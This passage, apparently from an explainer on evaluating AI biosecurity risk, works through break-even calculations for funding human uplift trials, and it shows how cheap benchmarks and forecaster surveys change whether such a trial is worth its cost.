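5. If the answer is still unclear, compare the price of the full experiment with the value of what it could change, and check that the result would arrive before the decision becomes hard to reverse.

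The comparison in the last step needs a rough calculation:

break-even value = cost / (probability that the effect is real × power)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system doubles novices' odds of completing Active Site's core sequence, and that a company which learned this would add safeguards. The actual trial cost $1.9 million and had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. It would be worth running if the safeguards prevented at least $26 million of harm, since 1.9 / (0.2 × 0.36) is about 26. The trial with 440 people per arm would have cost about $4.8 million on the earlier assumptions and had a 90% chance of detecting the doubling, so its break-even value is $27 million. If the harm is worth less than about $26 million, neither trial pays for itself. Above $27 million, the larger one is the better buy. (This leaves out the cost of false alarms and any other use of the results.)

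Cheap tests change the first probability. If a benchmark shows that the model still can't choose the right DNA fragments, that probability might fall from 20% to 5%, which would raise the smaller trial's break-even value to about $106 million. If the model passes every on-screen test, the probability rises and the trial becomes easier to justify.

Forecasts can help evaluators decide whether an experiment is worth funding, even though nobody can put an exact price on preventing a biological attack. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts of the risk also became noticeably more similar after they saw the 2025 trial's results, but they saw each other's forecasts at the same time, so the results may explain only part of the change. Before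 paying for an experiment, an evaluator could ask a similar panel how each possible result would change its estimate of the risk. If the answers barely differ, the money would be better spent on another experiment.
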